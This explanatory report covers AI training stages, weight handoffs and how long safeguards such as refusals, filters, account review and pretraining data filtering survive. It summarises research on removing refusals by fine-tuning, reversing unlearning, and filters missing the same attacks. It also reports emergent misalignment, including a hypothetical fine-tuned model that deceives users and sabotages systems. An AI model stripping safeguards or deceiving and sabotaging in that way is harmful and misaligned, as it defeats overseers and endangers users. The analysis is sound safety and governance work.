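# Who controls each stage of AI training, and which safeguards last after a model is handed over

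## Training stages, the parties involved and the kinds of safeguard

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

Developers build AI models in stages, and different organisations can control different stages. A laboratory might train a model and sell access to it over the internet. A hospital might train the same model further on its own notes, and a phone maker might put a small version on a handset. A handoff happens when control over a stage, or over the model's weights, passes from one party to another. Safety claims usually describe a model before the handoff, while the party making the claim still controls it, and whether they hold afterwards depends on which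 safeguards they relied on.

### How a language model is made

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is one of the fullest public accounts of the training process. The team trained six models and published the pretraining data, the code and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each stage starts from the checkpoint produced by the previous stage, so later parties inherit whatever an early stage did to the weights.

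Before training, the developer chooses the model's training data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes how developers collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. This is the first chance to make a model safer. Leaving out certain virology papers, for instance, may make it less useful to someone attempting dangerous biology. But filtering at this scale is expensive and error-prone, and whether a document counts as harmful often depends on who is reading it and why.

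In the next stage, pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across a large body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model, with about 375 billion weights, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language, and it uses most of the computing power. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few others can afford to redo this stage. A downstream party, meaning anyone who hosts, modifies, builds on or uses the model after the developer, therefore usually takes the pretraining as given. Later training can add to the model's knowledge or make the model less likely to use it.

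Mid-training continues the pretraining exercise on a smaller body of selected data. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this meant about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The team also raised the amount of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens during the stage. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes mid-training as a bridge that strengthens chosen abilities while preserving general ones. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Because the term is so loose, a developer's safety claim that a topic was removed from the pretraining data does not rule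 out that the topic appeared in the mid-training data.

Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction-following (including when to abstain). It then merged their weights into a single model, which took a few minutes. Finally, it used supervised fine-tuning to train the merged model to imitate worked examples.

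Developers also do much of their safety training at this stage. They reward answers that human raters judge helpful and harmless, and they train the model to decline known attack prompts. This stage is small compared with the earlier ones. The supervised fine-tuning of the largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the total across pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, and all of post-training took about 13 days. The model therefore learns this behavior in a short, late part of its training, and anyone who can continue the training can use the same methods to change it. How well refusals withstand such changes has to be tested by experiment.

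Fine-tuning by a customer continues the model's training, usually on a much smaller dataset. The customer may do it on the developer's platform, without holding the weights, or on a private copy. Fine-tuning can teach a general model to read radiological images, and it can also change what the model refuses. A downstream party can also start from an earlier version of the model if the developer has released one. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose release includes every intermediate checkpoint, as does the K2-Horizon release. Someone who starts from a checkpoint saved before post-training has no post-training refusals to remove, because the model never learned them.

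The last stage is use, which doesn't change the model's weights. The business running the model writes standing instructions (the "system prompt"), connects tools such as web search or a code runner, and may filter inputs and outputs. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system built from several models plus an interface, web access and content processing. Whoever operates the system can change these layers without any training. Instructions are a weaker form of control than they seem. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 security studies, that the business's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved web page all reach the model as tokens in one sequence. Current models have no mechanism that enforces a ranking among them.

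### The parties

The developer trains the original model. A cloud host owns the computers that run the model, and sometimes those used to train it. A downstream modifier trains the model further or changes its weights in some other way. A device maker builds the model into a phone, laptop or car. The deploying business uses the model, for example as a customer-service assistant, and chooses its instructions and tools. The end user types the requests.

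Other documents divide the field differently, and their terms can mislead. Zhou and colleagues use "developer" for the business that builds an application on someone else's model. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for a party that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and "deployer" for one that uses the system under its own authority. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, applies those definitions to identify who held each role when harm occurred. The Act also separates providers of models from providers of the systems built on them, a distinction that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) examines. Anyone comparing two vendors' documents should check which party each term refers to.

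One organisation often holds several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It gives OpenAI as an example of a research laboratory that is also a model provider and a chatbot operator, and notes that a cloud company may also train models and distribute applications. The map is densest around large model developers, because the search started with them, and it misses private deals.

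A party's options for dealing with a problem depend more on what it operates than on its title. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop and was published by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, uses the example of sexual imagery made without the subject's consent. The developer can screen the training data, and both the developer and any later modifier can add content filters. A site that hosts models can refuse those built to produce such images, and an application builder can detect the images and let users report them. Partnership on AI also notes that a hosting service that runs models on its own machines can monitor usage much as an application builder can.

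*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds that no single entity controls the whole chain from an AI system's developer to the people the system affects. Software suppliers have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, and *Regulating AI Agents* warns that this works badly when the responsible party lacks practical control. A business that reaches a model through a reseller cannot confirm which model it is using without extra technical checks, according to Zhou and colleagues.

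### Five kinds of guarantee

When a company calls a model safe, it may be making any of five quite different claims.

| Guarantee | Plain example | What has to stay true |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing ability:** the model cannot do the dangerous thing | The developer kept certain virology papers out of training, and the model cannot give expert help with a dangerous virus | Nobody trains the knowledge back in or supplies it through documents and tools |
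| **Trained disposition:** the model could do it but tends not to | A user asks how to build a bomb and the model refuses | Nobody trains the refusal away, and users do not find a wording that gets round it |
| **Outside block:** something around the model stops bad requests | A filter reads each message and rejects requests for malicious code | Every request still passes through the filter |
| **Observation and withdrawal:** someone can see misuse and end it | The developer spots an account running a fraud scheme and closes it | The developer still sees the traffic and can still cut off access |
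| **Promise or legal duty:** someone has undertaken, or is obliged, to act | A company commits to reporting serious incidents to a regulator | The obligation still covers the party in control, and that party learns of the incident |

Missing abilities and trained dispositions are both trained-in safeguards, so they go wherever the model's weights go, at least until someone changes them. They are hard to tell apart in a quick trial, because a model that cannot help and a model that declines to help both leave the user without an answer. Distinguishing them takes a more demanding test, such as deliberately fine-tuning the model towards the bad behaviour to see what it can then do, which Partnership on AI suggests for open models. A vendor who reports only a refusal rate has given evidence that the model is disposed to refuse, but no evidence that it lacks the ability.

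Refusals also fail without any retraining. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, all made through prompts. Developers therefore add external safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring. These provide an extra layer of protection, and the operator can update a filter overnight without changing the model. They also use computing power, and some attacks get past them. More important for anyone receiving a model, they are part of the service around it and are not included in a copy of the weights.

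Promises and legal duties, unlike the other safeguards, apply to organisations. Developers including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU AI Office. The AI Act itself requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers. The guidelines also set out when a party that modifies a model becomes a provider itself and takes on a provider's duties. These obligations don't change the model's weights, and they work only if the obliged party finds out what is happening and has some means of responding.

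A safety guarantee applies to particular weights, used behind particular filters, monitored by a particular party and run under particular instructions. A handoff can remove any of these conditions. Suppose a developer tests its assistant with a filter in place and finds that it almost never helps to write malicious code. If the developer then ships the weights to a customer without the filter, the result is still accurate for the system tested, but it is weak evidence of how the customer's version will behave. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) proposes a safety system for small models running locally because models outside a managed service may lack its surrounding controls, and responsibility for safe operation shifts towards whoever deploys them.

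A guarantee can lapse even if the weights don't change. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of AI agents in small and medium-sized firms, found that compliance depended far more on how the firm configured the model than on which model it chose. Vendors specify tasks precisely in evaluations, while a busy firm may describe the job in a sentence. This is one study of one kind of use, but the mechanism is general enough that buyers should ask what instructions the vendor gave the model during testing.

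### From staged release to questions of access

The modern argument about handing models over dates largely from February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and explained that the company would publish only a much smaller version, for fear that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI then followed what it called staged release, publishing larger versions in May, August and November to give others time to study the effects of each. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. When OpenAI published the full version in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Staged release let OpenAI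 control when each version came out, but not what people trained it to do afterwards.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers should focus on how people can use a model rather than on what information to share or conceal, because a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool they can use remotely. Shevlane proposed giving users limited access to the tool while keeping the file. This requires controls on use, such as vetting customers or monitoring requests, and on modification and reproduction, because a user who can retrain the model can remove the limits on its use. Withholding only part of a system does not solve the problem. When Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, it was unusable except to people who found a substitute online, who could then use it without restriction. Shevlane preferred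 a cloud service, now commonly called a closed API, in which customers send requests to a model but never hold its weights. This could concentrate power in technology companies, but Shevlane replied that governments or other bodies could regulate decisions about access or take them over.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through an application, access through an API, downloadable weights, and fully open release with training data and other components. A developer can start with a closed API and publish the weights later, but cannot undo publication, because every downloaded copy keeps working. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, as Bengio and colleagues note, but determined users will find another copy. The developer can issue a corrected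 version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Weights can also leak before a developer chooses to publish them. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release, while its makers were still planning to publish in stages. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) records that the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked a week after the company began taking requests from approved researchers.

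By 2025 attention had moved from what developers release to who can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) showed that two models at the same level of release can differ greatly in how accessible they are. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B or a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, but the first required at least eight specialised processors, costing about $200,000 before servers, while the second ran on a personal computer. People who cannot afford the hardware can rent it from a cloud host, which then has some power to monitor or refuse their use of the model, even though the weights are public. No host has that power over someone who runs the small model at home.

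A scale of openness also has no obvious place for a bank that runs a developer's unpublished weights inside its own network. Zhou and colleagues sort deployments by which party controls which layer. They distinguish a public API, a private deployment that the customer controls or audits, a service bought through an intermediary, and an edge or decentralised deployment in which different parties' machines run different parts. On that view, the bank's installation resembles a public download in a way the scale does not show, because in both cases the developer's filters work only if whoever runs the model chooses to keep them.

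## How to work out who controls what in a given arrangement

Every safeguard depends on someone being able to act, for example by retraining the model, reading its traffic or closing an account. You can find out which safeguards remain after a handoff by asking who can change, observe, stop or replace the model at each stage of its life.

Changing a model means altering its weights, by training it further, merging it with another model or editing the weights directly. Observing it means seeing the data and results during training, and the requests and answers once people use it. A party can stop a model if it can end a training run or cut off someone's use. It can replace a model if it can give the people using it a different version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists similar things a company can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate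 of requests, revoke access, update safeguards and withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the company can no longer do any of these for that copy.

These are practical powers, which can differ from legal rights. A contract may forbid a customer to retrain a model, but a customer with the weights and a suitable computer can still do it. A useful test is whether the party could act tomorrow without anyone else's cooperation. A party's power to stop someone from using a model usually depends on whether the user needs something from that party each time, such as a server or a login. Someone running a downloaded copy on their own machine needs nothing from that party.

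The procedure is then:

1. List the stages: pretraining, mid-training, post-training, any later fine-tuning, and use.
2. For each stage, write down every party that can change, observe, stop or replace the model.
3. Beside each safeguard, write the power it depends on.
4. Strike out every safeguard whose power has passed to someone else.

The third step takes some care because safeguards depend on different powers. A filter needs someone who can observe each request and stop it, so a developer's filter ends when the developer loses that power. Account review needs someone who can watch a customer over days or weeks and then cut them off. A promise to repair faults needs the power to replace the model. Refusals don't need anyone to operate them, but they may no longer hold once someone other than the developer can change the model.

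Striking out a safeguard means that the developer can no longer vouch for it, not that it has failed. The new holder of the power has to replace it or show that it still works.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, does much the same for published weights. It takes an existing set of risk procedures and flags each one that assumes the developer still controls deployment. For models whose risks are tolerable only with extra safeguards, the original procedures relied on checking customers' identities, restricting API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model. All three require users to access the model through the developer, so they fail once the weights are public.

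The same marking works on a safety argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out how a hypothetical developer might argue that its assistant adds little risk. The developer claims that it will correct a dangerous deployment within a month, and that the safeguards will stay in place, partly because no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. Both claims are reasonable for an API, which is the case the paper covers. If a customer holds the weights, the developer can no longer make the correction itself, and the claim about outsiders needs new evidence about that customer.

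### One model under five arrangements

Suppose a developer makes an assistant called Heron, small enough to run on a good laptop, and offers it in five ways. In the table, the private-network customer receives readable weights and has no connection back to the developer, and a separate device maker locks the weights and controls updates. Real deals vary on these points. The table omits users' ability to see their own conversations and stop using the model, because every user has it.

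| Arrangement and stage | Change | Observe | Stop | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All five:** pretraining to post-training | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| **Closed API:** fine-tuning | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| **Closed API:** use | Developer | Developer; customer, for its own users | Developer; customer, for its own users | Developer |
| **Hosted fine-tuning:** fine-tuning | Developer; customer, through the developer's tools | Developer and customer | Developer and customer | Developer and customer |
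| **Hosted fine-tuning:** use | Developer | Developer; customer, for its own users | Developer; customer, for its own users | Developer; customer, among its own versions |
| **Private network:** fine-tuning | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| **Private network:** use | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| **On-device:** fine-tuning | Device maker | Device maker | Device maker | Device maker |
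| **On-device:** use | Device maker, by update | Only the user, unless the device sends reports | Device maker, while the device connects | Device maker, while the device connects |
| **Open weights:** fine-tuning | Anyone with a copy | Whoever trains that copy | Whoever trains that copy | Whoever trains that copy |
| **Open weights:** use | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

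In hosted fine-tuning, the customer can change the model, but the developer can still observe and stop what the customer does. A customer could train away the model's refusals, but as Toh and Jain point out, the developer can detect the attempt and revoke the resulting model. The device maker, by contrast, can send out a corrected model but may never learn that one is needed.

The private-network and open-weights rows look alike, but the developer at least knows who the private customer is and has a contract with them.

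Whoever can replace a model can also invalidate a safety result. Solaiman and colleagues note that the model behind an API can change without notice, while someone who hosts a copy locally keeps the same version. A bank that spends a month testing Heron through the API may be using a different version the next month. Tse and colleagues advise developers to retest the affected parts whenever the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially. Those are also good times to fill in the table again.

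### What each layer is worth

The table lists the safeguards that a handoff removes, but not how much protection is lost. In an example with invented numbers, Heron receives 10,000 harmful requests. Its refusals stop 95% of them, a filter stops 90% of the rest, and account review stops 60% of what remains, so 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 20 requests succeed.

| Safeguards still working | Calculation | Harmful requests that succeed |
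|---|---|---|
| Refusals, filter and account review | 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 | 20 |
| Refusals and filter | 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 | 50 |
| Filter and account review, with refusals trained away | 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 | 400 |
| Refusals only, with unmodified weights and no filter | 10,000 × 0.05 | 500 |
| None, with refusals trained away | 10,000 | up to 10,000 |

The first row is the closed API. A hostile customer might reach 400 through hosted fine-tuning if the developer noticed nothing during training and the filter stopped the same share of requests as before. The 500 applies to a private installation whose owner didn't change the weights or add a filter. The last figure is "up to" 10,000 because a model may lack the ability to fulfil some of the requests even after its refusals are removed.

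The last row requires only one skilled team that knows how to retrain a model. That team can strip out the safeguards once and publish the result, as Tse and colleagues observe, and ordinary users can then download it. The number of harmful requests also wouldn't stay at 10,000, since people who want such help have a reason to seek out the version that gives it.

### Why the layers are not independent

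The multiplication above is exact only because the filter's 90% is a share of the requests that had already got past the refusals. Researchers normally test each safeguard by itself, on a full set of harmful requests. Multiplying those separate results can mislead, because the usual rule for layered defences holds only if the layers fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

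Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that may not. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same requests, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the layers' misses. It is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the layers tend to miss the same requests.

Suppose Heron's refusals miss 5% of harmful requests and its filter, tested separately, misses 10%. If ρ is zero, 50 of 10,000 harmful requests get past both, and 20 succeed after account review. If ρ is 0.3 (again an invented number), about 246 get past both and about 98 succeed. The filter then stops only about half of the harmful requests that the refusals let through, though it still stops 90% in its own test. At worst, every request that gets past the refusals also gets past the filter, so 500 get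 past both and 200 succeed.

The overlap also affects how much protection is lost after a handoff, because a filter that mostly catches what the refusals already stop is useful mainly as a backup. In that worst case, a customer who drops the filter loses no protection at first, because the filter wasn't catching anything that the refusals missed. But if the customer then trains the refusals away, the filter is no longer there to stop the 9,000 of the 10,000 it would have caught.

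Layers can miss the same requests because they share an origin. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed guardrail system for generative AI, warns that layers built on the same training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure fail together. Suppose that 100 of Heron's 10,000 harmful requests use a trick that defeats all three layers, and that the original percentages hold for the other 9,900. About 120 requests then succeed, and adding more layers with the same weakness cannot bring the number below 100.

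In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two AI checkers that each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A fixed set of rules paired with one AI checker came close to the rate expected under independence. This is a reason to prefer layers of different kinds, although Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the defences.

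Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers against Vicuna-7B, a small open model. When they attacked six safeguards one at a time, 47% of harmful requests succeeded against every one. When they attacked all six together, 57% succeeded. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests implied. A seventh safeguard, a classifier that screens prompts and answers, let through only 3% under that attack and 19% under another. Adding layers also has a drawback, since all seven together refused 83% of a set of harmless requests.

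Account review fits the percentage model worst, because it acts on accounts over time. According to OpenAI's *safety checks* page, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 first gets errors and a warning email, then loses access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. This process might stop most of 10,000 requests if they come from ten persistent accounts, but almost none if they come from 10,000 people who each ask once.

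Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring effort. In their proposed test, hired attackers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each success takes. The test simulates bans by telling attackers when they would have lost an account and adding time to their score, based on a separate estimate of how hard it is to get a new one. Someone assessing a handoff can subtract this added time to get a first estimate of the protection left without bans. The surest method is still to test the exact combination of safeguards that the new holder will run.

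### Common errors

A licence clause does not remove the licensee's technical ability to change the model, and it is hard to enforce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, and cites an argument that developers cannot sue people who received the model from a licensee. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reports no known case of a model creator going to court over its responsible-use terms, even where there was clear evidence of misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, modified copies that people upload again do not reliably carry the original restrictions. A licence still has some value with an identifiable company, which will probably comply to avoid legal trouble, but very little with an anonymous downloader.

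Another error is to assume that an open model includes the filters on its developer's website. If Heron seems to decline every dangerous request there, the site may have blocked those requests before Heron answered. Solaiman and colleagues warn that filters hidden behind an interface can skew people's view of the model. A filter published with the weights helps against accidental misuse, but whoever runs the model can choose not to use it.

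Published test results need the same check, because one document can include results for the weights alone and results for the model with safeguards around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how safely the model handles difficult conversations, run without the surrounding safeguards. It also reports a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in which a safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the requests it was meant to refuse, so that figure does not describe the weights alone.

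Whoever hosts a model can't always see how people use it. Hosting can mean running the model as a service or just renting out the machines. If the host only rents out the machines, the tenant runs the software, and the host may be able to switch off a machine but not read the requests sent to the model.

Even a developer that runs its own service has gaps in what it can monitor and stop. OpenAI has a monitor that checks for AI agents exceeding their instructions, but some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor cannot join them into a full history or pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI can tie behaviour to a particular end user of a business's application if the business includes an optional identifier with its traffic. Without that identifier, OpenAI may know that the application is producing harmful requests but not which user to cut off.

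## Which safeguards survive further training

To test how long refusals and missing abilities will last after a handoff, researchers fine-tune a protected model on either harmful material or ordinary text until the unwanted behaviour returns. They count the training steps (single updates of the weights), tokens or dollars this takes. In these tests, the safeguards that developers add in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Leaving knowledge out of pretraining works for longer, though in some cases less than $100 of computing undoes it.

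### Refusals taught in post-training

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Tse and colleagues list this as an accident risk of open weights, because fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets has weakened models' safety training. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes, for example, can't assume that the model still refuses everything it refused before.

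Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals needs very little data. One method tested in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) was fine-tuning on just 51 examples. The paper compared Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion) before and after removal, measuring how often they complied with dangerous requests and how well they did on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. After removal, the rate reached as much as 95%.

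Removing the refusals hardly changed the models' knowledge. On the biology questions, the smallest Llama model scored about 55% and the largest about 85%, with or without refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the knowledge score by the compliance rate to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give, and they call the difference before and after removal the safety gap. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both of those Llama models, the smaller model's estimate would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 and the larger model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The two would look about equally safe with their refusals intact, but the larger one would give more dangerous help without them. The gap widened with model size in both families, and a developer that tests only the intact model will not see it.

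The estimate is rough because it combines answers to two different sets of questions. These models also had only ordinary safety training. Removing that training by fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, and larger models lost less. Another removal method left quality almost unchanged.

Some protections designed to go deeper than refusals are not much more durable. One is "unlearning", in which a developer tries to train dangerous knowledge out of a finished model. The review *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it.

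One explanation is that safety training changes very little inside the model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study of how safety training decays, cites the hypothesis that this training only slightly shifts the direction of the model's decisions. The study also finds that narrower fine-tuning data pushes the model back more strongly towards its earlier behaviour. If that holds generally, a firm that trains on a single type of document runs a greater risk than one that trains on a mixture. According to the same study, a model that has lost its safety training can regain it quickly, so a customer who notices the damage can often repair it.

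The kind of post-training may also affect how well safeguards last. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for beneficial traits in general kept its good behaviour better under harmful fine-tuning and hostile prompts than a comparison model trained with the same amount of compute. This is evidence that developers can slow the loss of good behaviour, but not that they can prevent it.

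### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also spoil behaviour unrelated to the training data, an effect that Betley and colleagues (2025) named emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, as Bengio and colleagues recount, models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious advice on unrelated topics.

The effect matters for handoffs because the party doing the fine-tuning may have no reason to look for it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing legitimate requests, after which the model deceives its users and sabotages systems. The ministry would probably check whether the model had stopped over-refusing, but it might not check how the model answers unrelated questions.

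The same paper, which describes its evaluation as the largest so far, tested models at checkpoints during fine-tuning. The models learned the intended task before they became misaligned. In one example, a model trained on insecure code had learned the task and was still aligned at step 8, but at step 40 it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Sometimes the two overlapped, but stopping when the model was 75% to 87% of the way to mastering the task still kept it aligned.

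On this account, much of the problem comes from training for longer than the task requires. Only the party running the fine-tuning can avoid this, and it needs to test saved checkpoints on questions outside the task because the problem doesn't show up in the task score.

### Knowledge left out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests how long the effect of filtering pretraining data lasts. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of these and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The stricter version, without the classifier, removed about 8% of the pretraining documents,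 including plenty of harmless biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology text of the kind they had removed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training protections. When the models were fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics did not change, whereas the post-training protections quickly stopped working. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

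A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Connecting the model to a search engine or a document store can have the same effect. The team points out that a user with that search engine could have found the material without the model, which limits the extra harm. A developer that hosts its own model can even benefit from this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a restricted library.

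Training for 10,000 steps need not be expensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues had themselves argued that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They expect getting the data to be harder. The benchmark they used and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and the benchmark contains only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous information.

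Other researchers have tested filtering on different material. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine. They removed medical documents and then, once every 50 training steps, used some of those documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

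| Study | Model size (weights) | What counted as recovery | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Regaining knowledge on a biology test | Up to 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Predicting medical text as well as an unfiltered model | At the largest size, 1.5 times as many tokens as after unlearning (whole documents removed) or 13 times (words and phrases removed) |
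| Glarou and Jaggi | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Predicting medical text as well as an unfiltered model | At the largest size, 0.10 million tokens with filtering alone, 2.09 million with suppression added |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Matching an unfiltered model on viral proteins | At the largest size, 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, or $47 to $79 |

The figures are comparable within a study but not between studies. Filtering alone withstood about 300 million tokens of further training in one experiment and 0.10 million in another, partly because the experiments used different models, filters and criteria for when the safeguard had failed. For example, a model can recover its ability to predict medical text and still do poorly on medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi kept fine-tuning their suppressed model well past the point where it matched an unfiltered one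 at predicting text, and it still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

Their main result is that recovery took 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with filtering alone, up from 3 times in their smallest model. General ability fell little, though ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell somewhat more. But recovery still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion they trained the model on, so an attacker would need very little further training.

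Rathi and Radford found that an ordinary model needs only about 1/7,000 as much computing to predict medical text as well as their largest model trained with medical words removed from its data. That ratio measures how much medicine the filtered model failed to learn, not how much computing it would take to teach it afterward. A more practical finding is that filtering and refusal training can work together. After the same refusal training, the word-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

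Larger models lost more from filtering in both the medical and the protein experiments. The evidence conflicts on whether they are also harder to restore. The share of the original training effort needed to restore a model fell with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but rose with size when Maiwald and colleagues restored the prediction of viral sequences. None of these studies tested a model above 6.9 billion weights, and the largest open models are much larger.

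*Beyond Data Filtering*, a 2025 paper, presents a method that steers the target knowledge into a chosen set of weights during pretraining, which the developer can then delete before release. In tests on an artificial two-language task and on biology articles from Wikipedia, the method gave a better balance than data filtering between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest, and it withstood adversarial fine-tuning better than unlearning did. It uses more computing than ordinary training, but Maiwald and colleagues note that methods of this kind let a developer get two models from one training run, a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

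A developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence unless it also discloses what it removed, how much, and how it checked that the filtering worked. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering had disclosed any of these details precisely. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suspect that results depend heavily on how a developer filters, and they cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

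### Good dispositions set in pretraining

Adding text to the training data might influence how a model behaves, just as leaving text out can keep it ignorant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each that differed only in the material about AI in their training data. The first used ordinary web text, and the second used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving well under pressure for one model and badly for the other.

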